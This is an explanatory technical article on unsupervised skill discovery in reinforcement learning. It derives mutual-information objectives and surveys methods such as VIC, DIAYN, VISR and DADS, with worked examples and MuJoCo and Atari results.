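# Unsupervised skill discovery by maximising mutual information between skills and states

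## What does it mean to learn skills without a reward?

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent practises a range of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. A simulated four-legged robot might learn to walk north, walk south, turn on the spot and roll over without a task score. The learning system instead computes its own score, usually one that is high when an observer could tell the behaviours apart by the states the agent reaches. Researchers hope that one of these behaviours, or a few in sequence, will accomplish most of a later task.

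### The setting

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in a series of time steps. At each step the agent observes a state s, which for a robot is usually a list of positions, joint angles and velocities, and picks an action a, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). The agent picks actions using its policy, π(a|s), which is a probability distribution over actions for each state and is in practice computed by a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state, often of fixed length, after which the simulator resets. Ordinarily the environment also returns a number at every step, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ usually makes later rewards count for less.

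Writing the reward is often the hard part. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, it learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. A more detailed reward takes tuning and may still produce unwanted behaviour, and if the reward comes from human judgement, people have to keep judging. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives these as reasons to train in two phases. During pretraining, the agent interacts with the environment without a task reward. It is then given a task with a reward, and reuses what it has learned.

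*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways that earlier work has reused learned skills: having a higher-level controller pick skills instead of individual actions, planning with a learned model of the environment's dynamics, and sending the agent to a goal with no further training. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) describes a simpler option, choosing one skill and continuing to train it with the task's reward.

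### One policy, many skills

These methods train a single skill-conditioned policy, π(a|s,z), because a separate network for every behaviour would be wasteful. The extra input z is the skill label, either one of N categories or a vector of real numbers. A skill is the policy's behaviour when z is held fixed. The designer usually chooses the distribution of labels, p(z), in advance, for example by making all N categories equally likely.

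Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a skill label z from p(z) at the start of an episode.
2. Run the policy to the end of the episode with that z, and store the states it visits together with the label.
3. Update a model on the stored data. In the commonest version the model is a discriminator, q(z|s), which learns to guess the label from the state as any classifier would.
4. Use the model to compute a reward for the states the agent visited, and update the policy on that reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

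The reward in the last step is intrinsic, meaning that the learning system computes it without reference to a task. The rest of the loop has changed little. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) still draws z once per episode and holds it constant.

At first the label barely affects what the agent does, because the network's weights are random, but even a tiny difference is enough for learning to start. If label 3 happens to tip the robot slightly to the left more often than the other labels do, the discriminator can learn to detect this. States on the left then give a slightly higher reward under label 3, so the policy learns to go left more often under that label.

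### Entropy and mutual information

Turning "an observer could tell them apart" into a number takes two definitions from information theory. The entropy of the skill label,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

measures how uncertain an observer is about the label before seeing anything. Capital letters stand for random variables and small ones for their values. The logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat. With N equally likely labels each term has p(z) = 1/N, and the sum comes to log N. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen a state:

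H(Z|S) = −Σ p(s,z) log p(z|s).

Here p(s,z) is the joint probability of drawing label z and finding the agent in state s. Depending on the method, the state may be the last one in an episode or any state along the way.

Mutual information compares the joint distribution with what it would be if labels and states had nothing to do with each other:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log [ p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z)) ].

It is zero when the label has no influence on the states, and positive otherwise. The joint probability factors in two ways. If one writes p(s,z) as p(s) p(z|s), then p(s) cancels inside the logarithm, what remains is the log of p(z|s)/p(z), and

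I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

If one writes it as p(z) p(s|z), then p(z) cancels instead, and

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

In skill learning, the mutual information between a skill label Z and a state S can be written in two ways, both given in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016). *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calls H(Z) − H(Z|S) the reverse form and H(S) − H(S|Z) the forward form. The reverse form is high when there are many labels and the label can be inferred from the state. The forward form is high when the skills together cover many states but the states each skill reaches are predictable. The two forms are equal for any given policy, but they need different models. The reverse form needs a discriminator, as in VIC, DIAYN and VISR, and the forward form needs a model that predicts states from the label, as in DADS.

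The reverse form also shows that I(S;Z) cannot exceed H(Z), because with a finite set of labels H(Z|S) is at least zero. It equals zero when every state identifies its skill with certainty. For N equally likely skills, the maximum score is log N, which is 0.69 nats for two skills and 3.91 for fifty. Once the score reaches this maximum, the only way to raise it is to add labels.

The log N argument does not carry over to continuous labels, because their entropy can be negative, and the true mutual information has no such ceiling. The quantity that a method optimises in practice may still have one. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) write the discriminator for continuous skills as a normal distribution with unit variance. If the labels come from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, a short calculation shows that the estimate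 cannot exceed d/2 nats, or 1 nat for a two-dimensional label.

### Two skills and three states

An agent has two equally likely skills in a world with three states, A, B and C. Under skill 1, it spends 80% of its time in A and 20% in B, so p(s|z₁) = (0.8, 0.2, 0). Under skill 2, it spends 20% in B and 80% in C, so p(s|z₂) = (0, 0.2, 0.8). Averaging the two distributions gives the overall share of time in each state, and Bayes' rule gives the probability an observer should assign to each skill after seeing a state.

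| State | Probability under skill 1 | Probability under skill 2 | Overall probability | Chance that skill 1 is running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Before seeing a state, the observer's uncertainty is H(Z) = log 2, about 0.69 nats. In A and C nothing remains of it. In B all of it remains, because both skills visit B equally often. B comes up a fifth of the time, so H(Z|S) = 0.2 × log 2, and

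I(S;Z) = log 2 − 0.2 × log 2 = 0.8 × log 2 ≈ 0.55 nats,

out of a possible 0.69. The forward form gives the same answer by a longer road. The overall distribution (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) has entropy 1.055, each skill's own distribution has entropy 0.500, and the difference is again 0.55. To collect the missing 0.14 nats the skills would have to stop sharing state B.

### From an unknown probability to a reward

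In the toy world, Bayes' rule gives p(z|s) exactly. For a robot with dozens of continuous state variables, nobody can compute it, because that would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. The standard workaround comes from Barber and Agakov's work on noisy communication channels. *The IM Algorithm* (2003) replaces the unknown p(z|s) with a model q(z|s) and shows that the mutual information calculated this way is never higher than the true value.

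The proof takes a few lines. For any positive number x, log x ≤ x − 1. Fix a state s, put x = q(z|s)/p(z|s), and average over the labels that could have led to s:

Σ p(z|s) log [ q(z|s) / p(z|s) ] ≤ Σ q(z|s) − Σ p(z|s) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over labels with p(z|s) > 0. The second inequality holds because the p(z|s) sum to 1 and the q(z|s) sum to at most 1. So the average of log q(z|s) is never larger than the average of log p(z|s). Averaging over states as well, and putting q into the reverse form, gives

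I(S;Z) ≥ E[ log q(z|s) − log p(z) ],

where E is the average over labels drawn from p(z) and the states the policy visits under them. This is a variational lower bound: a quantity that sits below the target for every choice of q and touches it when q equals the true p(z|s). The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(z|s) to q(z|s), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, averaged over states.

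In the example, suppose the discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 instead of 1 to the correct skill in A and C, and 0.5 to each skill in B. The bound is then 0.8 × log 0.9 + 0.2 × log 0.5 + log 2, or about 0.47 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.55 nats. Training the discriminator further would close the gap without changing the agent's behaviour.

The right-hand side of the bound is an average over the states the agent visits, and expected reward is also an average of that kind. So one can hand the quantity inside the brackets to any reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward for being in state s under label z:

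r(s,z) = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

With N equally likely labels, the reward is log N + log q(z|s). It is nearly log N when the discriminator's guess is confident and correct, and zero when the guess is no better than chance. A confident wrong guess gives a large negative reward, because log q has no lower bound. With the timid discriminator above, skill 1 receives 0.59 in state A and zero in B, and would receive −1.61 in C. Training on this reward therefore favours spending less of skill 1's time in B, which would also raise the mutual information.

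Barber and Agakov's procedure alternates between improving the channel with q fixed and refitting q with the channel fixed. Both updates raise the same bound. In skill learning, the policy and the environment together act as the channel, which takes a label as input and outputs a state. The match is only approximate. Zheng and colleagues point out that the discriminator learns from stored data, some of it produced by older versions of the policy, so q approximates the label probabilities for past behaviour but is used in place of the current ones.

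The idea of rewarding an agent for this kind of influence comes from empowerment. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it as the largest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry about its sensor reading n steps later. Gregor and colleagues replaced the fixed list of actions with a policy that reacts to each state, and researchers in skill discovery adopted the idea in that form. *COLLIE* (2026) still describes I(S;Z) as the typical choice.

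### The bodies and the scores

Most of the experiments run on a few simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes joints and contacts. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, lists them roughly by difficulty on its *MuJoCo* page. Hopper is a single leg that moves in a vertical plane. HalfCheetah also moves in a plane, and has nine body parts and six motor torques according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page. Ant has a torso on four legs, takes eight torques, and can move anywhere on the floor. Humanoid has arms and walks on two legs. It falls over easily and, according to Gymnasium's *Humanoid* page, takes 17 torques.

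Simulated bodies such as Ant come with standard rewards. Ant's standard reward is mainly for moving fast in one direction and staying upright, and skill discovery omits it during pretraining. The contents of the state vary between papers, which matters because a discriminator can only distinguish skills using the information it receives. By default, Gymnasium leaves Ant's x and y coordinates out of the agent's observations. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses a 29-number state for Ant, which is consistent with the 27 default position and velocity values plus those two coordinates. It also trains a four-legged robot and a humanoid from 64×64-pixel camera images alone, with a floor whose colour varies by position so that the agent can infer its location. Other experiments use an x-y prior, which restricts the input of the discriminator or prediction model to the agent's position.

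Point agents are much simpler, since each is a dot that its actions move directly. Eysenbach and colleagues start one in the centre of an empty box, and Campos and colleagues put one in a maze whose rooms join through narrow openings. The agent doesn't have to balance or coordinate legs, so any failure to explore must come from the objective or the training procedure. Drawing the agent's paths on a floor plan shows the failure.

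Researchers usually evaluate the learned skills by how much ground they cover and how much they help with a later task, neither of which appears in the objective. State coverage is the number of grid cells the agent enters. In their work on Lipschitz constraints, Park and colleagues divide the x-y plane into 1 × 1 cells, run 200 episodes with random labels, count the occupied cells, and average over eight training runs. The *METRA* experiments use the same cell size but only 48 episodes, and for HalfCheetah they count intervals along a line, so raw counts from the two papers are not comparable. Park and colleagues also report total coverage, which includes every cell the agent entered at any time in training. A method can score well on total coverage by wandering widely without retaining any repeatable skill, so they use it mainly to compare against pure exploration methods, which do not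 learn skills.

The usual way to test skills on later tasks is to freeze them and train a controller on top. Every few steps, the controller chooses a skill label based on the state and the goal, and the frozen policy selects the actions for that skill. In the version of AntMultiGoals that Park and colleagues use, four targets appear one after another, each at most 7.5 units from the ant along either axis, and the ant receives a reward of 2.5 for coming within 3 units of a target. HalfCheetahHurdle gives a reward of 1 for each hurdle the cheetah jumps. Skills that only produce different poses are of very little use to the controller in either task.

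Eysenbach and colleagues also fine-tuned skills for benchmark tasks. For each task, they initialised a policy with the weights of the skill that already scored best, and compared its progress with that of a randomly initialised policy. The pretrained policy learned faster on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. They did not count the pretraining steps in this comparison, assuming that unrewarded practice uses negligible resources or that many later tasks will benefit from the same pretraining. This is reasonable in a simulator but less so for a physical robot, because practice wears it out.

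## How do agents learn skills that an observer can tell apart?

The methods that infer the skill from the state all use some version of the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z). They differ mainly in which states the discriminator receives, what form the skill labels z take, and whether p(z) stays fixed during training.

### VIC: skills that end in different places

Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), the 2016 method of Gregor and colleagues, distinguishes skills by where they end. The policy has an extra action that stops the current skill. An agent that starts in s₀ follows a skill until it stops in some final state s_f, and the objective is the mutual information between the label and that final state, given the start:

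I(Z; S_f | s₀) = H(Z|s₀) − H(Z|S_f, s₀).

An observer who sees only the final state can't tell apart two skills that reach it by different routes. Suppose skill 1 always ends in one state, while skills 2 and 3 both always end in another. The agent then has two distinguishable skills, and to get the most variety it should choose skill 1 half of the time. It can divide the other half between skills 2 and 3 in any way.

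In its general form, VIC therefore learns how often to use each label as well as what to do under it. The learned distribution, p(z|s₀), is usually called the prior. Training follows the usual loop, but the reward r = log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀) is computed only once, when the skill stops. VIC then also updates the prior, raising the probability of drawing z in s₀ if the reward was higher than the average from that state and lowering it otherwise.

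Gregor and colleagues interpret the reward as the logarithm of a count of skills. Roughly, 1/p is the number of labels the agent could have drawn, and 1/q is the number that could plausibly have led to s_f. With 30 equally likely labels and a discriminator that narrows the candidates to three, q/p is (1/3)/(1/30) = 10. The agent has about ten distinguishable groups of skills, and its reward is log 10, or 2.30 nats. In *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) turned this interpretation into a metric, the effective number of skills, by exponentiating the average reward.

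The first test used a small grid and 30 labels. The agent could step in four directions or stay put, and after each step it had a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction. It learned to reach a different small patch of the grid for each label. The prior was fixed and uniform, which removed the step that updates it. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) treats this fixed-prior version as the standard form of VIC.

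The grid experiment used a linear function to choose actions. When Gregor and colleagues used neural networks instead, training failed, probably because the reward is noisy and keeps changing as the discriminator learns. Training worked when they alternated between freezing the reward while the policy learned and freezing the policy while the reward was updated. Even then, only some runs with continuous labels succeeded.

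### VIC without labels

These difficulties led Gregor and colleagues to a second algorithm, now known as implicit VIC, which has no separate label. The agent's own choices of action take its place. One network, πᵖ, picks each action from the history so far. A second network, π^q, sees the same history plus the final observation, and learns to predict which action the agent took. The reward for a trajectory is

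r = Σ [ log π^q(a_t | history, s_f) − log πᵖ(a_t | history) ].

An action earns a positive reward when knowing the agent's destination makes the action easier to guess. At a crossroads with four equally likely exits, each leading to a different place, the destination identifies the action, so the reward is log 1 − log ¼ = 1.39 nats. An action that does not affect where the agent ends up earns no reward. Training is easier than in the explicit version because any trajectory, even a random one, is a valid example of which actions led to which destination.

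On a 25 × 25 grid with four rooms, the agent reached an average of 6.0 nats with trajectories of 25 steps, which corresponds to about 403 different end points. With three blocks to push around a 6 × 6 grid, it reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states. In a third environment, the agent sees images of two handwritten digits. Its actions raise or lower one digit at a time, and the environment picks a random image of each digit. There are billions of possible pairs of images, but the agent controls only which of the 100 pairs of digits appears, so the maximum is 100 states. The agent reached 4.6 nats, or 99.5 states, so it had learned to tell the digits apart and ignore the handwriting.

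Implicit VIC has a problem in environments with random transitions, as Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed. The "skill" here is a whole trajectory, including the states the agent passed through. Its probability is therefore a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the full mutual information has two terms for each step:

log [ p(a_t | history, s_f) / p(a_t | history) ] + log [ p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t, s_f) / p(s_{t+1} | history, a_t) ].

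The original reward includes only the first term. If the environment is deterministic, both probabilities in the second term are 1, so omitting it changes nothing. Otherwise the missing term is positive on average and accumulates over the trajectory. Kwon offers two corrections. One learns the transition probabilities directly, which requires knowing the number of states, and the other approximates them with a mixture of normal distributions. All three versions did equally well in deterministic worlds. In a random grid with 35 rooms, the original failed to reach the distant rooms, while the mixture version reached every one.

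Whether the missing term is an error depends on what the reward should measure. If an agent has only one action, and a coin toss then sends it to A or B, the original reward is zero. The corrected reward is log 2, even though the agent controls nothing, because the trajectory includes the coin's result and so determines the final state. The corrected objective equals the entropy of the final state, so it also rewards variety that comes from chance. This did not hurt the corrected agent in the 35 rooms. When Kwon added a task reward of 100 for one special room and 1 for any other, the corrected agent found the best strategy and the original did not.

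### DIAYN: a reward at every state

Eysenbach and colleagues changed VIC in three ways in their 2018 method, DIAYN (for "Diversity is All You Need"). They fixed the prior, applied the discriminator to every state instead of only the last, and trained each skill to act as randomly as it could. The full objective is

F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S),

where A is the action. The first term is high when the label determines which states the agent visits. The second is the entropy of the actions taken in a given state, with all the skills pooled together. The third subtracts whatever the action reveals about the label beyond what the state already reveals. Its purpose is to make skills differ in their effects. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm holding a cup: if the cup doesn't move, an onlooker can't tell how hard the arm is gripping it, so grip force shouldn't count as a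 difference between skills.

In the reverse form the first term is H[Z] − H[Z|S], and the third splits in the same way, into H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]. Substituting both into F makes H[A|S] cancel, which leaves

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

The objective is much easier to train on when written as H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z]. H[Z] is largest when all skill labels are equally likely, so the designer fixes the prior to be uniform. H[Z|S] is low when the label is easy to infer from the state, and the discriminator, which predicts the label from the state, provides the usual upper bound on it. H[A|S,Z] measures how random each skill's actions are, and some reinforcement learning algorithms already maximise it.

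Randomness can help to spread the skills out. A skill that acts erratically will sometimes enter nearby states, and it remains recognisable only if other skills rarely visit those states. But the action terms also conflict with the first term, I(S;Z). If I(A;Z|S) were exactly zero, all skills would act alike in any state they shared. Because episodes begin from the same state or set of states, the skills would then move on to the same states with the same probabilities and never separate, so I(S;Z) would be zero too. Some actions therefore have to depend on the skill label, and a weight α on the action entropy sets how much.

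Eysenbach and colleagues varied α for a point moving in a box. With a small α, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. A larger α spread the skills over more of the box, but increasing it further made them hard to tell apart. Eysenbach and colleagues used α = 0.1 for all their other experiments.

DIAYN otherwise uses the usual training loop. Each label is one of N categories, often 50, and the agent receives a reward of log q(z|s) + log N at every step of an episode that lasts up to 1,000 steps. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds 0.1 times the entropy of the policy's actions to this reward. It learns from stored experience, so it can use each step in many updates.

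The constant log N matters when the agent can end an episode early, as Hopper does by falling over, even though no behaviour can change the constant itself. Without it, the reward could never be above zero, and the agent would lose the least by falling over immediately. With it, the reward is zero when the discriminator guesses at random and positive when it does better, so the agent no longer gains anything by ending the episode.

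A reward at every state also gives the policy much more feedback than a single reward at the end. Achiam and colleagues compared VIC and DIAYN using the same learning algorithm, and DIAYN learned faster, which they attributed to its denser reward. Skills can still share some states under this scheme. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a hallway that opened into a large room. All the skills went down the hallway, where they were indistinguishable and received little reward, because the room allowed them to separate and collect reward for the rest of the episode. Strouse and colleagues describe the difference from VIC as one of emphasis, with VIC's skills varying in their destination and DIAYN's varying more in their path.

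The formula is still in use. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the uniform prior and the reward, but trains several discriminators, each on a separate part of the robot's observations. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language models, where the label selects a way of answering.

### Why a learned prior shrinks to a few skills

Eysenbach and colleagues argue for the fixed prior with an experiment on HalfCheetah and two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They trained 50 skills with the usual uniform prior, then again with a prior that the algorithm updated during training. They measured exp(H[Z]), which is 50 if all labels are equally likely and 1 if the algorithm always draws the same one. With the learned prior, this number fell by about a factor of ten. They call this the "Matthew effect",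 after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for recognition in science going to people who already have it.

The update itself is reasonable. Let ℓ(z) be the average of log q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits, a measure of how recognisable the skill is. If the skills are held fixed, the prior that maximises Σ p(z) [ℓ(z) − log p(z)] is

p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z)).

Drawing the recognisable skills more often is also one step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to find how much information a noisy channel can carry. This would be correct if the skills were already fully learned.

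The problem is that skills are still unfinished early in training. Suppose that, out of 50 skills, five have by chance become fairly recognisable, with exp(ℓ) = 0.8, and the other 45 have exp(ℓ) = 0.05. After one update, each of the five is drawn in 12.8% of episodes instead of 2%, and each of the others in 0.8%. The effective number of skills drops from 50 to about 21. Each of the five gets sixteen times as much practice as each of the others, so the five improve faster. The discriminator is also trained on them more often, and in a state that several skills share it tends to assign a common label over a rare one. Both effects lower ℓ for the other 45 skills, and the next update makes them rarer still.

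The result is convincing evidence about learned priors but weaker evidence about VIC as published. The "VIC" in the comparison was DIAYN with the formula above in place of the uniform prior, whereas the original VIC algorithm adjusts its prior by small gradient steps, and its grid experiment kept the prior fixed. The measure also favours a uniform prior, which scores 50 over 50 labels by construction, even if all 50 skills are identical. Better evidence that the fixed prior yields better skills comes from a separate test of imitating 600 recorded trajectories, in which DIAYN matched the recordings more closely than the version with a learned prior did.

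*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) argues that DIAYN loses something valuable by fixing the prior, because a prior that depends on the state can represent which skills are available in each state. The paper also objects that DIAYN runs a single skill for the whole episode, and so doesn't penalise the agent for getting stuck on its back as long as the posture is recognisable. If the agent had to switch skills partway through, getting stuck would make the later skills indistinguishable and lower the rewards. The argument is plausible, but the experiments tested only DIAYN, not an agent with a learned prior and skill switching.

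Training with a uniform prior over many labels is hard for a different reason, which is that each label comes up rarely. Achiam and colleagues found this with all three methods they tried, and dealt with it by starting with few labels and adding more. Whenever the discriminator assigned the correct label a probability of about 0.86, they increased the number of labels by half, plus one, so 8 labels would become 13 and then 20. A single agent could then learn up to hundreds of skills. The number of labels changes during training here too, but it only grows, and every label in use gets equal practice.

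### VISR: skill labels that double as task descriptions

An agent that has learned its skills must still find the right one for a given task. With 50 discrete skills it can try each in turn, but the best behaviour may lie between two of them. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) introduced VISR, which replaces this search with a calculation that relies on a particular choice of label and discriminator.

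In VISR the label z is a vector of length one, drawn uniformly from all directions. The discriminator maps each state to another vector of length one, φ(s), which is its best guess at the label. Around this guess it places a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. With the concentration set to 1, its density is proportional to exp(φ(s)·z), and the normalising constant is the same for every state. Therefore

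log q(z|s) = φ(s)·z + constant.

Without the constant, the reward is the inner product φ(s)·z, which is 1 if the state's vector points in the direction of the label and −1 if it points the opposite way. A normal distribution, the more common choice for continuous labels, would add a term −½|φ(s)|², which varies from state to state unless the length of φ(s) is fixed.

A reward of this form makes it possible to use successor features. Define

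ψ(s,a,z) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ],

the discounted sum of the feature vectors the agent will meet if it takes action a in state s and then follows skill z. The value of skill z under its own reward is ψ(s,a,z)·z. More usefully, its value for any other reward of the form φ(s)·w is ψ(s,a,z)·w, which takes one multiplication and no further experience.

When a real task appears, the agent collects states and their rewards and fits a linear regression, r ≈ φ(s)·w. Suppose φ is (1, 0) in the east of a map and (0, 1) in the north, and the task pays 0.6 in the east and 0.8 in the north. Regression gives w = (0.6, 0.8), which is a valid skill label because it has length one. The agent sets z = w and immediately has a policy for the task, though it may never have practised with that exact label.

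VISR adds a step called generalised policy improvement. It draws ten more labels close to w and uses their successor features to estimate how well each of those skills would do on the task. At every state, it takes the action with the highest estimate from any of those skills. If the estimates are accurate, the resulting policy does at least as well as the best individual skill.

Hansen and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games, giving the agent the screen image as input. Each agent played for 250 million steps without seeing the score, then for 100,000 steps with it. The labels had five dimensions. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is a human player's score. "Random features" is VISR with an untrained network in place of φ, and DQN is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no pretraining.

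| Method | Steps with reward | Median score | Mean score | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISR with policy improvement | 100,000 | 8.99 | 109.16 | 12 |
| VISR without it | 100,000 | 6.81 | 102.31 | 11 |
| Random features with policy improvement | 100,000 | 3.60 | 40.01 | 10 |
| DIAYN, 5 labels | 100,000 | 1.55 | 16.65 | 6 |
| DIAYN, 50 labels | 100,000 | −2.53 | −24.13 | 0 |
| DQN | 10 million | 8.61 | 27.55 | 7 |

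VISR roughly matched DQN's median score with a hundredth of the rewarded experience. Its mean is much higher than its median because a few games account for most of the mean. On the median game, it covered about 9% of the distance from random to human play. The learned features clearly help, since random features gave less than half the mean and median scores. DIAYN with 50 labels did worse than random play on most games.

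To compare regression with search more cleanly, Hansen and colleagues ran a trained VISR agent for 50 episodes (or 100,000 steps, if that came first), giving it a random label in each episode. They then either kept the label that had scored best or fitted the regression to all the data. Regression gave a mean score of 109.16 and a median of 8.99, against 63.57 and 3.45 for keeping the best label, and it scored higher on 41 of the 57 games. This result was not guaranteed, because a game's score need not be a linear function of five features learned without access to that score.

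Pretraining alone was less impressive. VISR reached human level on seven games when it switched between random labels and never saw the score. An agent that received a small constant reward for staying alive reached human level on eight, although its median score was much lower, at 0.29 against 3.77.

### Comparing whole trajectories, or changes from the start

Two further methods keep the discriminator but change what it sees, each to rule out a kind of skill its designers considered uninteresting.

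VALOR, from Achiam and colleagues, gives the discriminator observations from the whole trajectory. A discriminator that receives one position at a time can't distinguish running clockwise around a circle from running anticlockwise, because both skills visit the same places. VALOR's discriminator is a recurrent network that reads the trajectory in both directions, so it can use the order of the observations. Its input is only the differences between 11 evenly spaced observations, so two skills that stand still in different poses both produce only zeros and get no reward for being different. The discriminator isn't given the agent's actions, because the agent could otherwise signal its skill label through them and ignore the environment.

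This rules out motionless poses, but the differences include joint angles as well as position, so an agent could still earn the reward by waving its legs on the spot. In tests with a point, HalfCheetah, Ant and a swimming robot, Achiam and colleagues found that VALOR, VIC and DIAYN performed about equally well on their measures, though VALOR sometimes produced a different kind of behaviour. They caution that judging such behaviour is partly subjective.

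*Relative Variational Intrinsic Control* (Relative VIC; Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020) addresses VIC's tendency to learn skills that each take the agent to one fixed place, wherever it starts. VIC's discriminator takes both the first and last states as input, but if the last state already identifies the skill, the first adds no information and training does not reward using it. A skill such as "go to the top of the ladder" is of little use in a room the agent has never visited, whereas "move up" would still work there.

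Their remedy is a second discriminator, q_abs, that sees only the last state s_T. The reward is the difference between the two probabilities:

r = q(z|s₀,s_T) − q_abs(z|s_T).

Suppose an agent starts at a random position on a ring and has two skills. If the skills are "go to A" and "go to B", both discriminators identify the skill with certainty, so the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If they are "one step clockwise" and "one step anticlockwise", the last position alone gives no information about the skill, but the first and last positions together identify it, so the reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The reward corresponds to I(S₀;Z|S_T), but the method no longer maximises a lower bound on this quantity, because a poorly trained q_abs makes the reward too high.

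Baumli and colleagues trained 16 skills from images with VIC, using a fixed prior, and another 16 with Relative VIC. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, each VIC skill brought the arm to a single end position from any start, and the arm seldom unfolded. Relative VIC's skills instead turned the joints by a set amount from their starting position. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, VIC's skills divided up the top of the screen, which the agent had explored, and often did nothing when the experimenters placed the agent at the bottom. Relative VIC's skills were more like directions of movement and worked in both areas.

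In tests on six Atari games, a controller could choose between the frozen skills and ordinary actions. Relative VIC's skills sped up learning on most of the games compared with VIC's skills or no skills, though the results were mixed. Each game had three training runs, and settings were tuned separately for each game.

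## Does it matter whether the agent predicts the skill from the state or the state from the skill?

The methods described so far all use the reverse form of the objective, which predicts the skill label from the states, while forward methods predict states from the label. The two forms are equal for any given policy, and with perfect models they give the same reward in every state. But forward methods often produce different skills, and some researchers choose them because they expect better exploration. The differences come from the models people actually use, and most have little to do with the direction of prediction.

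### DADS: skills with predictable effects

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced the main forward method, DADS, in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. They wanted skills that an agent could plan with. Planning requires a model that predicts what will happen, and a model of everything a legged robot might do is hard to learn. A model of a single gait is easier to learn, because it only has to be accurate for that gait's motions. DADS therefore learns the skills and a predictive model of them together.

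Its objective is the mutual information between the label and the next state, given the current state:

I(S';Z|S) = H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,Z).

This is the forward form applied to single steps instead of to all the states a skill visits.

DADS learns a skill dynamics model, q(s'|s,z), which predicts the next state from the current state and the skill label z. Because it takes the label where an ordinary dynamics model takes an action, it has to capture both how the skill acts and what those actions lead to. Training maximises the average of log q(s'|s,z) over the transitions the agent has experienced.

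The objective is the average of log p(s'|s,z) − log p(s'|s). To turn it into a reward, Sharma and colleagues replace the first probability with q. The second is the probability of the next state when the label is unknown, which they approximate by averaging the model's predictions over L labels drawn from p(z):

r = log q(s'|s,z) − log [ (1/L) Σ q(s'|s,zᵢ) ].

The reward is high when the transition is likely under the current skill and unlikely under most others. Suppose four skills move a robot north, east, south and west, and the model predicts each step with a unit-variance normal distribution. If the steps are two units long, a step that lands exactly where the model predicts gets a reward of 1.35 nats, close to the maximum of log 4 = 1.39. If they are half a unit long, the four distributions overlap more, and an equally accurate step gets only 0.23 nats.

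In most of the experiments, the label was a vector of two to five numbers, each between −1 and 1, and L was 500. The model was a mixture of four normal distributions with variances fixed at 1, and it predicted the change in state instead of the next state. Sharma and colleagues rescaled these changes by their standard deviation in each batch of data, so the size of one unit depends on how much the agent currently moves. They generally withheld the agent's absolute position from the inputs to both the policy and the model, which helps a skill such as walking north work the same way anywhere on the floor.

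### Walking and planning with DADS

HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards with several gaits, and Humanoid learned to walk stably in different directions. Ant rarely flipped over. Sharma and colleagues attribute this stability to the objective, because the outcome of a fall or a flip is hard to predict. On Ant, two-dimensional continuous labels produced more varied paths than 20 discrete ones, and the direction of travel changed smoothly with the label.

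The skill dynamics model lets the agent use these skills on a new task without further training. To choose a label, the planner draws 50 candidates from a normal distribution and uses the model to simulate ten steps of each. It scores each simulated path with the task's reward, then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates, weighting each by the exponential of ten times its score. After ten rounds, the agent runs the chosen skill for ten real steps and plans again. If the task gives a reward only near the goal, the planner must look further ahead, so it draws 200 candidates, each a sequence of four labels held for 25 steps apiece.

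Sharma and colleagues tested the DADS planner on Ant, with goals up to 15 units from the centre along either axis. They compared it with a leading method that plans over individual actions, training that method's model on random movement, on attempts to reach random goals, or on attempts to reach the test goal. The DADS planner stayed closer to the goal on average than all three versions. However, DADS had a pretraining phase that the version trained on the test goal lacked, and an x-y prior that steered its skills towards locomotion.

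A policy trained with a task reward to reach goals within 10 units along either axis did about as well as the planner inside that range. Beyond it, the policy's performance dropped suddenly, while the planner's declined gradually as the distance grew from 5 to 30 metres. When the only reward was for arriving, the trained policy could not navigate at all, but the planner did about as well as it had with the more detailed reward, up to about 20 metres.

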